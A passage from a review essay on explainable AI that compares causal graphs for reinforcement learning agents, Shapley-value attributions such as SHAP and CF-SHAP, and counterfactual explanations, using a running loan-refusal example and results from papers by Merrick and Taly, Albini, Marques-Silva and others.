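A more recent method works only with trained model-free agents. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) argue that putting actions on links is unhelpful in strategy games with many units. Attacking units always damage the enemy base, so a spectator learns nothing new from a link from the units to the base. Their graphs instead show how the numbers of different units affect each other as a result of everything both players do.

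To build a graph, they replay the agent's games and, for every pair of variables, fit a model that predicts how one will change given the other and all the rest. They then compare the model's predictions when the other variable is average and when it is one standard deviation higher. They keep a link between the two variables if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign. With 14 variables, this method took half a second, compared with 7 to 21 seconds for two older methods based on independence tests.

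In one game of MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game, the graph for the current state linked blue barracks to more blue ranged units, and blue ranged units to fewer red heavy units. A few steps later, a ranged unit from the new barracks destroyed a red heavy unit. Such links are causal only if the chosen variables include everything that affects both of the linked variables. Zhang and colleagues assume this, but their MicroRTS variables are mainly unit counts, and the units' positions could also affect the outcome.

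They used the graphs to predict the agents' actions in four environments with 4 to 14 variables. The predictions were right 86% to 91% of the time. An ordinary decision tree did better in CartPole, the simplest environment, but up to 6 points worse in the other three. These figures cover only the states where the graph contained a cause for the action.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on eight experienced players of strategy games. The players answered all eight prediction questions correctly with the causal graphs, and four of eight when they had earlier states and Shapley-value scores instead. The researchers note that the study was too small for a statistical comparison. One expert was confused by a pair of links showing that heavy and ranged units each reduce the other, until the experimenter explained that they compete for the same production. The method cannot yet handle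 graphs with hundreds of variables.

Learned models may also give more stable explanations. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that explanations from a causal model learned alongside the policy varied 82% less than randomly generated ones in CartPole and LunarLander. This is weak evidence, because almost any systematic method should be more stable than random generation.

### Intervening and simulating

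Recorded games show only what the agent happened to do, which is why Yu and colleagues' graph missed the value of workers. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues instead add a small random change to each of the agent's actions and see how its total reward changes (*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 2025). They then learn a causal model with two variables, the total reward and a summary of the states and actions that best accounts for the changes in reward. The summary adds up a contribution from each feature at each moment, so a person can see which features mattered and when.

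The method revealed that an agent trained to swing a pendulum upright did better clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. A simulated table tennis robot lost reward when it swung its arm forward too early, and it had more trouble with balls near the outer edge of the table. These findings are useful to engineers, and the method produced them without a hand-drawn graph. But they explain why a policy tends to succeed or fail, not why the agent chose one action over another. For agents that receive images, the method would also need an extra step to turn the pixels into suitable variables.

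Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, do not use a fixed graph. They argue that a graph for a busy road would be too large to build and interpret, and would need constant updating as the traffic changed. Their method, CEMA, explains a self-driving car's action by starting from a moment before it and simulating many ways the traffic could have developed. It then checks which events tend to occur in the simulations where the car takes the same action, and which rewards differ when it does not.

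In the paper's example, a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, and CEMA answers that changing lanes reduces the time to reach the goal. When the passenger asks why it was faster, CEMA answers that the vehicle ahead is slower and is braking. Together, the answers give both the goal and the cause, as Madumal and colleagues wanted. In a user study, people rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as ones written by other participants, and the explanations increased trust. However, CEMA needs a model that can simulate the traffic. Such models are widely available for driving, but a model-free agent doesn't have one.

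Most of these methods still depend on people to choose variables with clear meanings, such as "barracks" or "distance to the car ahead". *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a way to learn the variables by separating the parts of the state that affect the agent's actions and rewards from those that don't. But the learned factors don't come with names. Zhang and colleagues chose their concepts by hand because, even when a program discovers the concepts, people have to do substantial work grouping and pruning them before anyone can use them in an explanation.

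## The case for dividing a prediction among features by game theory

Shapley values require neither a causal graph nor any concepts beyond the model's inputs. They come from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should share what its members earn together. An explainer treats the features of an input as the players and divides the difference between the model's prediction and a reference prediction among them. The refused applicant would get a list showing how much her unverified identity contributed to the refusal, how much her income contributed, and so on.

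The case for this approach is that it divides credit fairly. The smallest change to her application leaves out the guarantor and savings. To credit all four features the program uses, the explainer needs a rule for dividing credit when features work only in combination. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed one in 1953, and it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions.

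### Shapley's formula

Imagine the players joining a game one at a time. A player's *marginal contribution* is the amount by which the group's payoff changes when that player joins. This depends on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order:

φ(i) = sum over S of [|S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φ(i) is player i's Shapley value, M is the number of players, S is any set of players without i, and v(S) is the payoff S earns. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is i's marginal contribution to S.

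In the loan example, the reference is an approved applicant who has all five features. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, so the gap to explain is −1. We start with the reference application and swap in the refused applicant's values one feature at a time. In every order, exactly one swap turns the approval into a refusal, and we assign the whole gap for that order to that feature.

Swapping the phone contract never changes the decision, so we can ignore it and count the 24 orders of the other four features. Swapping x1 (identity) causes the refusal whenever the application is still approved at that point. Swapping x2 (income) causes it if identity has not yet been swapped but the guarantor, the savings or both have.

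| Features swapped earlier | Orders in which x1 causes the refusal | Orders in which x2 causes the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| x2 only | 2 | – |
| x3 only | 2 | 2 |
| x4 only | 2 | 2 |
| x3 and x4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 14 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

Identity's share of the gap is therefore 14/24, or 7/12, and income's is 3/12. The guarantor causes the refusal only when income alone comes before it, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so its share is 1/12. Savings also gets 1/12 for the same reason, and the phone contract gets 0.

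Shapley values are the only way of dividing the payoff that always satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gap.
- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference, such as the phone contract, gets nothing.
- Symmetry: features that always contribute equally, such as the guarantor and savings, get equal shares.
- Linearity: if the bank averaged the scores of two programs, each feature's share would be the average of its shares for the two programs.

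### SHAP

The best-known version for machine learning is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a sum of numbers, one for each feature. One of these methods, LIME, fits a linear model to the original model's behaviour around a single input. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have three properties they considered desirable: the numbers add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

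A model usually can't run with features missing, so the method has to define what it means for a feature to be absent. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's average prediction for cases that share the known values in S. These averages are hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee often approximate them by filling in the absent features with values from a reference set, such as the training data, regardless of the known values. The two versions can give different results when features are correlated. In either version, the shares explain how the prediction differs from an average prediction.

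The number of feature sets is also a problem, because five features have 32 possible sets but 30 have more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of sets and fits a linear regression to the results. The regression weights the sets so that its coefficients would equal the Shapley values if it included every set.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness proof applies only once someone has chosen v, and doesn't settle how to choose it. Two explainers who fill in absent features differently can both satisfy every axiom and give the applicant different answers. The proof therefore doesn't show that each prediction has one correct set of shares, though it is often taken to.

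### Making the reference part of the question

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) treat this freedom as a useful part of the method. They prove that when an explainer fills in absent features from a set of references, each feature's share is an average of the shares calculated with one reference at a time, as in the loan example. With a single reference r, the shares explain why the model's output was f(x) rather than f(r). A feature with the same value in both cases gets a share of zero, much as Lipton's difference condition requires.

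Merrick and Taly conclude that the person asking should choose the references. For example, if a student asks why grading software gave her a B+, the useful comparison is with work that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all submitted work. They call their procedure *formulate, approximate, explain*.

The explainer formulates the question by choosing the references. Merrick and Taly describe a model trained on data from the lending company Lending Club to predict whether a borrower will default. The model gave one high-income borrower a score of 0.28, which was too risky under a cut-off that accepts 15% of applications. They compared the borrower first with all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, and then with only the accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05.

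| Feature | Share, compared with all applicants | Share, compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts rank first in both comparisons. But a borrower who saw only the first column would think that her debts, credit score and income had nothing to do with the rejection. The amounts assigned to these three features are larger in the second comparison partly because the gap to explain is larger, but their combined share of the gap also rises, from almost nothing to nearly a third.

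To approximate the answer, the explainer samples references from the chosen group and calculates the shares for each one. If there are too many features to try every order, it also samples orders. The final shares are averages over a sample, so they have a margin of error, which Merrick and Taly calculate in the usual way as 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size.

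This margin can be large. In another example, a model predicted that people would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. With 100 references, the 95% confidence interval for the share due to the time of day ran from −36 to 15 rentals, so it was unclear whether the hour raised or lowered the prediction. With the full test set, the interval was 0 to 5.1.

The last step is to explain the result in a way that shows the variation behind the average. The time of day had an average share of only 3 rentals, yet it had the largest share of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. Merrick and Taly grouped the references by the shares they produced. The time of day added 140 rentals to the prediction when compared with one group of quiet hours, and took away 247 when compared with a group of busy hours. These effects nearly cancelled out in the average, so a manager who saw only the average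 would have thought that the time of day hardly mattered.

### Bringing in the foil

When a classifier has more than two outputs, a question may name a particular foil. Rathi (2019), in *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, answers "Why P not Q?" in two parts. The features with positive Shapley values for P explain "Why P?", and those with negative values for Q explain "Why not Q?". For one iris flower, petal width favoured the predicted species and petal length counted against the foil.

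These are the two separate explanations that Miller complained about. The linearity axiom offers a simple way to combine them. If the payoff is the score for P minus the score for Q, each feature's share is its Shapley value for P minus its Shapley value for Q. Yin and Neubig subtracted their erasure scores in the same way.

Rathi also uses the shares to generate counterfactuals, by replacing only the features that count against Q with values from similar cases. For the iris, this meant lengthening the petal from 1.4 cm to between 3 and 4 cm. However, his list of counterfactuals begins with the original flower, which cannot be a counterfactual to itself.

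Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, combine the two methods in the opposite direction, with a method called CF-SHAP that first finds a set of counterfactuals and then uses them as the references. They argue that even a reference set of accepted customers may consist mostly of people very unlike the applicant. An applicant with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with long-standing customers who own their homes. CF-SHAP compares her with her nearest counterfactuals, who are people in a similar position whom the bank accepted.

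For the loan rule, suppose the references are the two smallest counterfactuals, one with identity and income and the other with identity, guarantor and savings. Compared with the first, identity and income each get 1/2. Compared with the second, identity, guarantor and savings each get 1/3. Averaging the two gives:

| Feature | Reference has all five features | References are the two counterfactuals |
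|---|---|---|
| Identity | 7/12 | 5/12 |
| Income | 3/12 | 3/12 |
| Guarantor | 1/12 | 2/12 |
| Savings | 1/12 | 2/12 |
| Phone contract | 0 | 0 |

The guarantor and savings count for more than before, because one of the references depends on them completely. But the average merges two routes to approval into one list, so the applicant can't tell that income is an alternative to having a guarantor and savings.

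Shapley values also don't show which way to change a feature. Albini and colleagues illustrate this with two refused customers whose features have similar Shapley values, even though one customer needs to raise the most important feature and the other needs to lower it. CF-SHAP therefore adds an arrow to each feature, pointing from the customer's value towards the counterfactuals' average.

They tested CF-SHAP on three public datasets, using the 100 nearest accepted cases as references. It scored higher than other Shapley-based methods on "counterfactual-ability", a measure of how well the shares suggest changes that would overturn the decision. They designed this measure around the purpose of CF-SHAP, so the result shows that the method does its intended job, but not that customers find it useful. In 2023 Albini and others also proved that Shapley-style attributions and counterfactual explanations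 are equivalent under certain conditions.

### Choosing references to suit the person

*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) goes further and lets the references depend on what the person wants and believes. The references must have the outcome she is asking about, and she can also require them to match her on certain features, such as age. Of the remaining reference groups, the method chooses the one whose shares lead her to the action with the highest expected benefit, given her preferences. Watson adds this as a fifth axiom, *rationality*, and proves that only his "rational Shapley values" satisfy all five.

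His example is two imaginary patients, Bert and Ernie, who have identical medical data and the same high predicted risk that their diabetes will progress. Bert can't imagine giving up bread and pasta, and Ernie can't imagine giving up meat. Watson assumes that a low-fat diet is slightly better for losing weight, while a low-carbohydrate diet also lowers blood pressure. Ordinary Shapley values put the most weight on body mass index for both men, which favours the low-fat diet. With references chosen for each patient, the shares were:

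| Feature | Bert | Ernie |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 94.9 | 42.6 |
| Blood pressure | 29.2 | 66.9 |

Both columns are correct for their references, and each points to a diet the patient could stick to. But a doctor who saw the two columns without the references might think the model had treated identical patients differently. The method also requires the patients' preferences and beliefs as numbers, which explainers rarely have. Watson allows people to rank candidate explanations informally instead.

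Choosing the references can also make an audit more sensitive. Watson trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score that some American judges use when deciding on bail, and examined the defendants it rated as most dangerous. He compared them with 356 others who were also at most 33 years old and had at least one prior offence, but whose scores were in the lower half. The share due to race differed more between Black and white defendants in this comparison than when he used the whole dataset as the reference. A company that picked its own references could therefore make a biased model look fairer than it is, so an auditor would want to choose them independently.

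### Whether the shares answer the question

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that Shapley values answer contrastive questions well. Ordinary SHAP explains why the output was f(x) rather than the average output, and one of their complaints is that there may be no case that would produce this foil. If all 32 possible loan applications were equally common, the average output would be 10/32, which no applicant can get.

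Merrick and Taly's proposal solves this problem, since every reference is a case with its own output. Kumar and colleagues accept that the proposal addresses a different question, but note that someone still has to specify the references. They also object that the calculation runs the model on inputs that mix two cases and might never occur in reality.

Another complaint is that people explain an event by selecting some of its causes, while Shapley values divide the credit among all of them. Kumar and colleagues take an example from Miller's review, about a beetle that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. Asked why this beetle has long wings when another doesn't, people prefer to cite the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Dividing the credit among all three factors seems to miss this difference.

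In the example, the division of credit for a beetle with both mutations depends on the reference. If the reference beetle has neither mutation and lives at another temperature, the temperature gets 2/3 of the credit and each mutation gets 1/6. But if the reference beetle has the same two mutations and lives at another temperature, the temperature gets all the credit. The explainer can make the answer selective by choosing a reference that shares the background conditions, as Merrick and Taly recommend.

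Their proposal does not answer the complaint about averaging. Kumar and colleagues point out that changing one feature to the reference's value has a definite effect, but this effect is only one of the many marginal contributions averaged to give the Shapley value. Verifying the refused applicant's identity alone would change nothing, although that feature has a share of 7/12.

The shares can even be the same for rules that call for different actions. Suppose a bank considers only identity and income, and an applicant who has both is turned into one who has neither by swapping one feature at a time. If the bank requires both features, the first swap causes the refusal, so each feature is responsible in half of the orders. If either feature is enough, the second swap causes the refusal, and each is again responsible in half. The refused applicant sees shares of 1/2 and 1/2 under either rule,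 but must change both features under the first rule and only one under the second.

This problem doesn't arise when a model adds up its features. A feature's share is then its weight multiplied by its distance from the reference, and changing the feature to the reference's value removes exactly that share of the gap. Kumar and colleagues argue that the linearity axiom suits such models and is much less justified for others. For the loan rule, Shapley values reasonably summarize how far each feature separates the two applicants, but the flipping sets are a better guide to what the refused applicant should do.

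### Thinning out counterfactuals

Shapley values can help simplify a counterfactual by showing which of its changes to drop. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) does this with a method called COLA (Counterfactuals with Limited Actions). COLA starts with counterfactuals from any existing method, which often change more features than necessary. It then calculates each feature's Shapley value, using the counterfactuals as references, and makes only a limited number of the changes. It picks these at random, with each feature's chance of being chosen proportional to the size of its Shapley value.

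Suppose the original counterfactual gives the loan applicant all five features and the limit is two changes. COLA is most likely to draw identity and income, which are enough for approval. But it could also draw identity and a guarantor, which are not enough, so someone needs to check the result.

For a group of people, COLA also has to choose which counterfactual to use as each person's reference. It picks the matching that minimizes the total size of the changes, a calculation known as *optimal transport*. You and colleagues tested this on four datasets with twelve types of model and five ways of generating counterfactuals. On average, COLA achieved the full effect of the original counterfactuals with 26% to 45% of their changes, and 80% of the effect with 13% to 25%. On a German credit dataset, the full effect took about three changes per person instead of seven.

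No other way of choosing references achieved the full effect, including using the training data, as ordinary SHAP usually does. This supports Albini and colleagues' view that shares are more useful for finding changes when the references are counterfactuals. The 80% figures matter less to an individual, since an applicant who gets most of the way to approval may still be refused. COLA was close to the best possible solution when it started with counterfactuals from DiCE, but further from it when it started with nearest neighbours.

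Counterfactuals can also be used to explain Shapley values. In *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions*, Si and Pei (2024) consider organisations that pool their data and share the proceeds by Shapley value. They explain why one organisation earned more than another by finding the smallest set of records that would reverse their ranking if transferred from one to the other.

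### Agents and language models

An explanation of a reinforcement learning agent can divide any of several quantities among the features. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) divides the agent's performance, meaning its expected total reward. In this game, v(S) is the expected reward when the agent can observe only the features in S. When features are hidden, the agent acts on an average of its usual policy over the states that fit what it can observe.

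They show that earlier work, which divided the agent's own estimate of its future reward among features, did not measure how much each feature contributes to the agent's performance. Suppose a taxi agent can see how much the passenger will tip but takes the same route regardless. The tip raises the agent's estimate, so it gets a share of the estimate. But hiding the tip would not change how the agent drives or what it earns, so the tip's share of the performance is zero. In 2025 the same researchers introduced a single framework for explaining what an agent does, what it achieves and what it expects to achieve.

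With language models, the players are usually words or passages in the prompt, and the payoff is a score for the model's answer. When answers are sampled at random, the same prompt can produce different ones, so an irrelevant word may get a share just because the answers with and without it happened to differ. This violates the dummy axiom. Fixing the randomness avoids the problem, as does using the probability of a given answer as the payoff instead of scoring a sampled answer. *llmSHAP* (2025) examines which of the axioms still hold under different ways of running the calculation.

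Another difficulty is that words often matter in combination, as "not" and "good" do in "not good". *SPEX* (2025) estimates the effects of combinations as well as of single words. It can handle inputs with about 1,000 parts by assuming that only a few of the possible combinations matter. On long inputs, its estimates reproduced the models' outputs more accurately than those of methods that give each part a single number. A method of this kind would distinguish the rules of the two banks that produced identical shares, because having both features adds to the effect of each under one rule and is redundant under the other.

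## Whether different contrast cases give different reasons

The refused applicant could receive several explanations of the same decision, even though the bank's rule stayed the same. In her nearest counterfactual, the reasons are identity and income. Shapley values also attribute part of the decision to the guarantor and savings, in amounts that depend on the reference. If the explainer's choices can change the reasons this much, the explanation may reflect those choices more than the system. Defenders of contrastive explanation reply that changing the contrast case changes the question, so the answer should change too.

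### When counting and Shapley values agree

The variation could come from the contrast case or from the method. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way to separate the two in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*. They started with a simple method from Mothilal and others (2021) that generates a set of counterfactuals and scores each feature by the fraction of them in which it changes. A feature that changes in 80 out of 100 counterfactuals gets a score of 0.8.

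They proved that this count equals a Shapley attribution that uses the same counterfactuals as references, provided that:

- the count is normalised, so that each counterfactual has one unit of credit to split equally among the features it changes;
- the Shapley calculation uses only the model's decision (1 or 0) and ignores its score;
- every changed feature is needed, so that undoing any of the changes, singly or together, brings back the original decision.

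The two smallest counterfactuals for the loan are "identity and income" and "identity, guarantor and savings". Without normalisation, a plain count gives identity 1 and the other three features 1/2 each. These scores add up to 2.5, while Shapley values have to add up to the gap of 1. The plain count also ties income with the guarantor. Normalising puts income ahead because income shares its counterfactual with one other feature, while the guarantor shares its own with two.

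Using the decision rather than the score matters because changes that are all needed for a decision can affect the score by different amounts. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score at least 60. An applicant would score 20 with neither a verified identity nor sufficient income, 50 with only a verified identity, 30 with only sufficient income, and 80 with both. She needs both changes to be approved, so a normalised count gives each feature half the weight. But Shapley values based on the score give identity 40 points and income 20.

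The proof takes one counterfactual at a time, since the Shapley values for several references are averages of the values for each reference. It starts with the refused application and swaps in the counterfactual's values in random order. If every change is needed, the application is approved only after the last one. Game theorists call this a *unanimity game*, because each changed feature has a veto. Each of the c changed features is equally likely to come last, so each gets 1/c. The unchanged features never make a difference and get 0. The normalised count gives the same numbers for each counterfactual, so the averages over the counterfactuals are also equal.

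The loan rule shows what happens when some changes are not needed:

| Feature | Normalised count, reference has all five | Shapley values, reference has all five | Either method, references are the two smallest counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1/5 | 7/12 | 5/12 |
| Income | 1/5 | 3/12 | 3/12 |
| Guarantor | 1/5 | 1/12 | 2/12 |
| Savings | 1/5 | 1/12 | 2/12 |
| Phone contract | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |

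With the all-five reference, counting gives the phone contract as much credit as identity, because it credits every changed feature equally, whether or not the change was needed. Removing the phone contract from the reference doesn't fix this, because the count would then give the other four features 1/4 each, while the Shapley values would stay the same.

Albini and colleagues extend the result to other rules from game theory, as long as the rule divides credit equally among players who all have a veto. So when every change is needed, the reasons depend entirely on which counterfactuals the explainer uses, not on which of these rules it applies. For example, income would get half the credit if the bank used only the first of the two counterfactuals, and none if it used only the second.

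They measured the effect of each condition on three public datasets: HELOC (home equity credit lines), Lending Club (loans) and Adult (incomes from the 1994 US census). They trained a tree-based model on each and used the 100 nearest cases with the opposite decision as counterfactuals. To make these minimal, they used a program to find the changes they could undo while keeping the opposite decision. Then they compared the feature rankings before and after each step for 1,000 cases, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

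| Step | Rank correlation, before and after |
|---|---|
| Normalising the count | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Using the decision instead of the score, original counterfactuals | 0.89 |
| Using the decision instead of the score, minimal counterfactuals | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Making the counterfactuals minimal, Shapley values | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Making the counterfactuals minimal, counting | 0.03 to 0.77 |

Changing the contrast cases altered the rankings far more than changing the formula did. The very low figure of 0.03 overstates this effect, since much of the shift must come from the way counting credits incidental changes. Shapley values already discount those changes, so 0.43 to 0.84 is a fairer measure of how much the contrast case matters.

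Albini and colleagues also tested how useful the rankings were, for example by measuring how often changing only the top-ranked features changed the decision. The Shapley methods performed about equally well, although their rankings differed. So these tests can reveal a poor method, such as plain counting, but they don't identify one correct set of references.

### Credit for irrelevant features

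Some researchers in logic-based explanation raise a more basic objection, that Shapley values can misrepresent which features matter at all. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call a feature *relevant* to a decision if it belongs to at least one fixing set (a minimal set that guarantees the output) or, equivalently, to at least one flipping set. The phone contract is therefore irrelevant. They calculated Shapley values as SHAP does, averaging the output over all possible values of the absent features, and found that irrelevant features can get more credit than relevant ones.

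Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features. The model's output is:

| | x2 = 1 | x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 = 0 | 3/2 | −1/2 |

The case to explain has x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, so the output is 1. While x1 = 1, the output would be 1 for any value of x2, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. But x1 gets a Shapley value of 0, and x2 gets 1/4.

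To see why, we start from the average output over all four inputs, which is 3/4. Fixing x1 first raises the average to 1, a contribution of +1/4. Fixing x2 first raises it to 5/4, and fixing x1 after that lowers it to 1, a contribution of −1/4. The two contributions of x1 average 0. Those of x2 are +1/2 and 0, which average 1/4.

To find out how common such results are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked the 65,534 rules that four yes-or-no features allow once the two that always give the same output are excluded. In 62% of these rules, an irrelevant feature got more credit than a relevant one in at least one case. In 12%, a relevant feature got no credit in at least one case.

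The problem is less common in individual explanations than these figures suggest. Each rule covers 16 cases, and the researchers found that an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of cases and ranked first overall in about 0.2%. The survey also weights all the rules equally, including many that a lender would be unlikely to use because a feature helps in one combination and hurts in another. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can occur with any number of yes-or-no features, and Létoffé and colleagues construct models with smooth numerical outputs that also have it.

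One reply is that the two methods answer different questions. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that each way of defining the payoff comes with its own idea of what makes a feature unimportant. Splitting the two-feature example into separate references, as Merrick and Taly recommend, shows what the Shapley values were measuring:

| Reference (x1, x2) | Its output | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
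|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | +1/2 | +1 |
| Average | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The credit for x1 is zero because it averages two opposite effects. All the credit for x2 comes from the comparison with (0, 0). The only minimal counterfactual is (0, 1). With that as the reference, x1 gets all the credit and x2 gets none, as the logical definition requires.

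The same holds for any rule with yes-or-no features if the explainer uses all the minimal counterfactuals as references and looks only at the decision. Each counterfactual then changes one flipping set, and the Shapley values divide the credit among the features in that set, so a feature gets credit exactly when it is relevant. The objection therefore applies to averaging over all possible inputs, not to Shapley values in general.

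The critics anticipated part of this reply. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) defends its definition of relevance as one that researchers in logic have used since the 1990s. It also reports initial experiments suggesting that using particular references ("baselines") is even more problematic than averaging. The example supports this claim for references chosen without regard to the case, since with (0, 0) as the reference, the irrelevant x2 gets twice as much credit as x1. The claim doesn't hold when the references are minimal counterfactuals.

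The critics propose keeping Shapley's formula but changing the game. In the version Létoffé and colleagues describe, a set of features scores 1 if its current values guarantee the output, and 0 otherwise. A feature's Shapley value is then zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) also suggests repairing SHAP by replacing the game.

For the refused applicant, the corrected game gives the same shares as ordinary Shapley values with the all-five reference. The shares match because a set of her missing features guarantees refusal exactly when the bank would refuse her even if she had everything else. So for the loan rule, using the corrected game is the same as choosing the strongest possible applicant as the contrast case. The two smallest counterfactuals also give the phone contract nothing, but they give identity 5/12. We can use logic to find which features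 deserve some credit, but not to decide how much each one deserves.

Létoffé and colleagues compared their program, nuSHAP, with SHAP on 11 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the programs' average agreement on the top five features ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers, and it was below 0.55 on nine of the datasets. Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs' results is true of the digits but not of the irises.

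### The choices behind a counterfactual

Using only minimal counterfactuals rules out irrelevant reasons, but someone still has to choose which one to show. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that lenders make this choice through technical settings that look neutral.

One such setting is the scale that makes different features comparable. Most researchers follow Wachter and colleagues and base it on how much each feature varies in the data. Barocas and colleagues point out that one year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of annual income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. Suppose an applicant would qualify at either lender with $7,500 more annual income or one more year in her job. On the first lender's scale, the raise is equivalent to a year and a half in the job, so the nearest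 counterfactual is the extra year. On the second's, it is equivalent to nine months, so the nearest counterfactual is the raise. The two lenders give her different reasons even though they have the same requirements. Neither scale accounts for how hard it would be for her to earn more or to wait another year.

American credit law leaves lenders a similar choice. They must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision, in practice no more than four. The official commentary on the rules suggests choosing the features on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people who narrowly passed or of all applicants.

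In a made-up example, a rejected loan applicant scores 40 points for income and 20 for length of employment. Compared with applicants who narrowly qualified, who average 55 and 25, her main weakness is income. Compared with all applicants, who average 45 and 30, her main weakness is length of employment. Neither comparison is meant to find the smallest change that would have got her the loan.

Barocas and colleagues think that principal reasons and counterfactuals serve different purposes. Principal reasons are the factors that counted most against the applicant, which she may deserve to know even if she can do nothing about them. She can use a counterfactual to work out what to do next. A method that looks for easy changes could therefore hide that the decision depended mainly on something she cannot change, such as her race.

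The choice of foil is also not obvious. A lender decides on an interest rate as well as on approval, and the changes that would get an applicant an expensive loan may differ from those that would get her a cheap one. The lender could let her choose the rate to use as the foil, choose one it considers right for her, or choose the most profitable one.

To choose the most helpful counterfactual for an applicant, the lender would have to know about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to give her more control. They conclude that partial explanations give new power to the decision maker, who can fill in whatever the law and the technical methods leave unspecified.

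### How many counterfactuals there are to choose from

This power matters more when people have many good counterfactuals, and the evidence suggests that they often do. In the German credit data that Ignatiev and colleagues studied, an average case had about 67 flipping sets. With numerical features, a single set can also allow many different values.

Even the word "smallest" may not pick out one of them. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a 25-year-old who earns €25,000. A model would give the other decision if that person were:

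- 35 and earning €65,000;
- 60 and earning €80,000;
- 70 and still earning €25,000.

The last option changes the fewest features, but the first is nearest when age and income are on comparable scales. In one set of experiments, the usual scores for proximity, plausibility and sparsity often varied more among the valid counterfactuals for a single case than between explanations chosen in different ways. A reader therefore can't tell from a good score how the explainer chose the explanation, and the explainer can still mislead with an accurate one.

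Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) point out in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* that different algorithms can also explain the same case differently, which is useful in some settings and causes conflict in others. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) notes that the explanation depends on the quality criteria an algorithm optimises, and that researchers rarely justify how they combine these criteria. According to *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry* (2023), the usual criteria help to find acceptable counterfactuals but not to choose between them.

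Explanations may also vary less in the type of reason they give, which is a more useful kind of variety. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons from sufficient ones, and finds that nearly all existing programs produce one type of sufficient reason. In the ordinary sense of these words, identity and income together are sufficient for the applicant's approval, but only identity is necessary, because both routes require it. A list of 67 sufficient changes might be less useful to her than one sentence about what they have in common.

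The choice of model can matter too, because developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individual people. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, compared methods that look for the smallest change with methods that look for counterfactuals similar to many real cases. The second group's counterfactuals were more robust to differences between models but required larger changes under any one model. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) still describes the right way to choose a counterfactual in this situation as "not obvious".

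The simplest response is to show people more than one counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues accepted that a varied set will often be more informative than the single closest one. But a person with 67 flipping sets could not do much with the full list. Barocas and colleagues also warn that enough counterfactuals would reveal the model, which gives companies a reason not to offer many.

### What would settle the dispute

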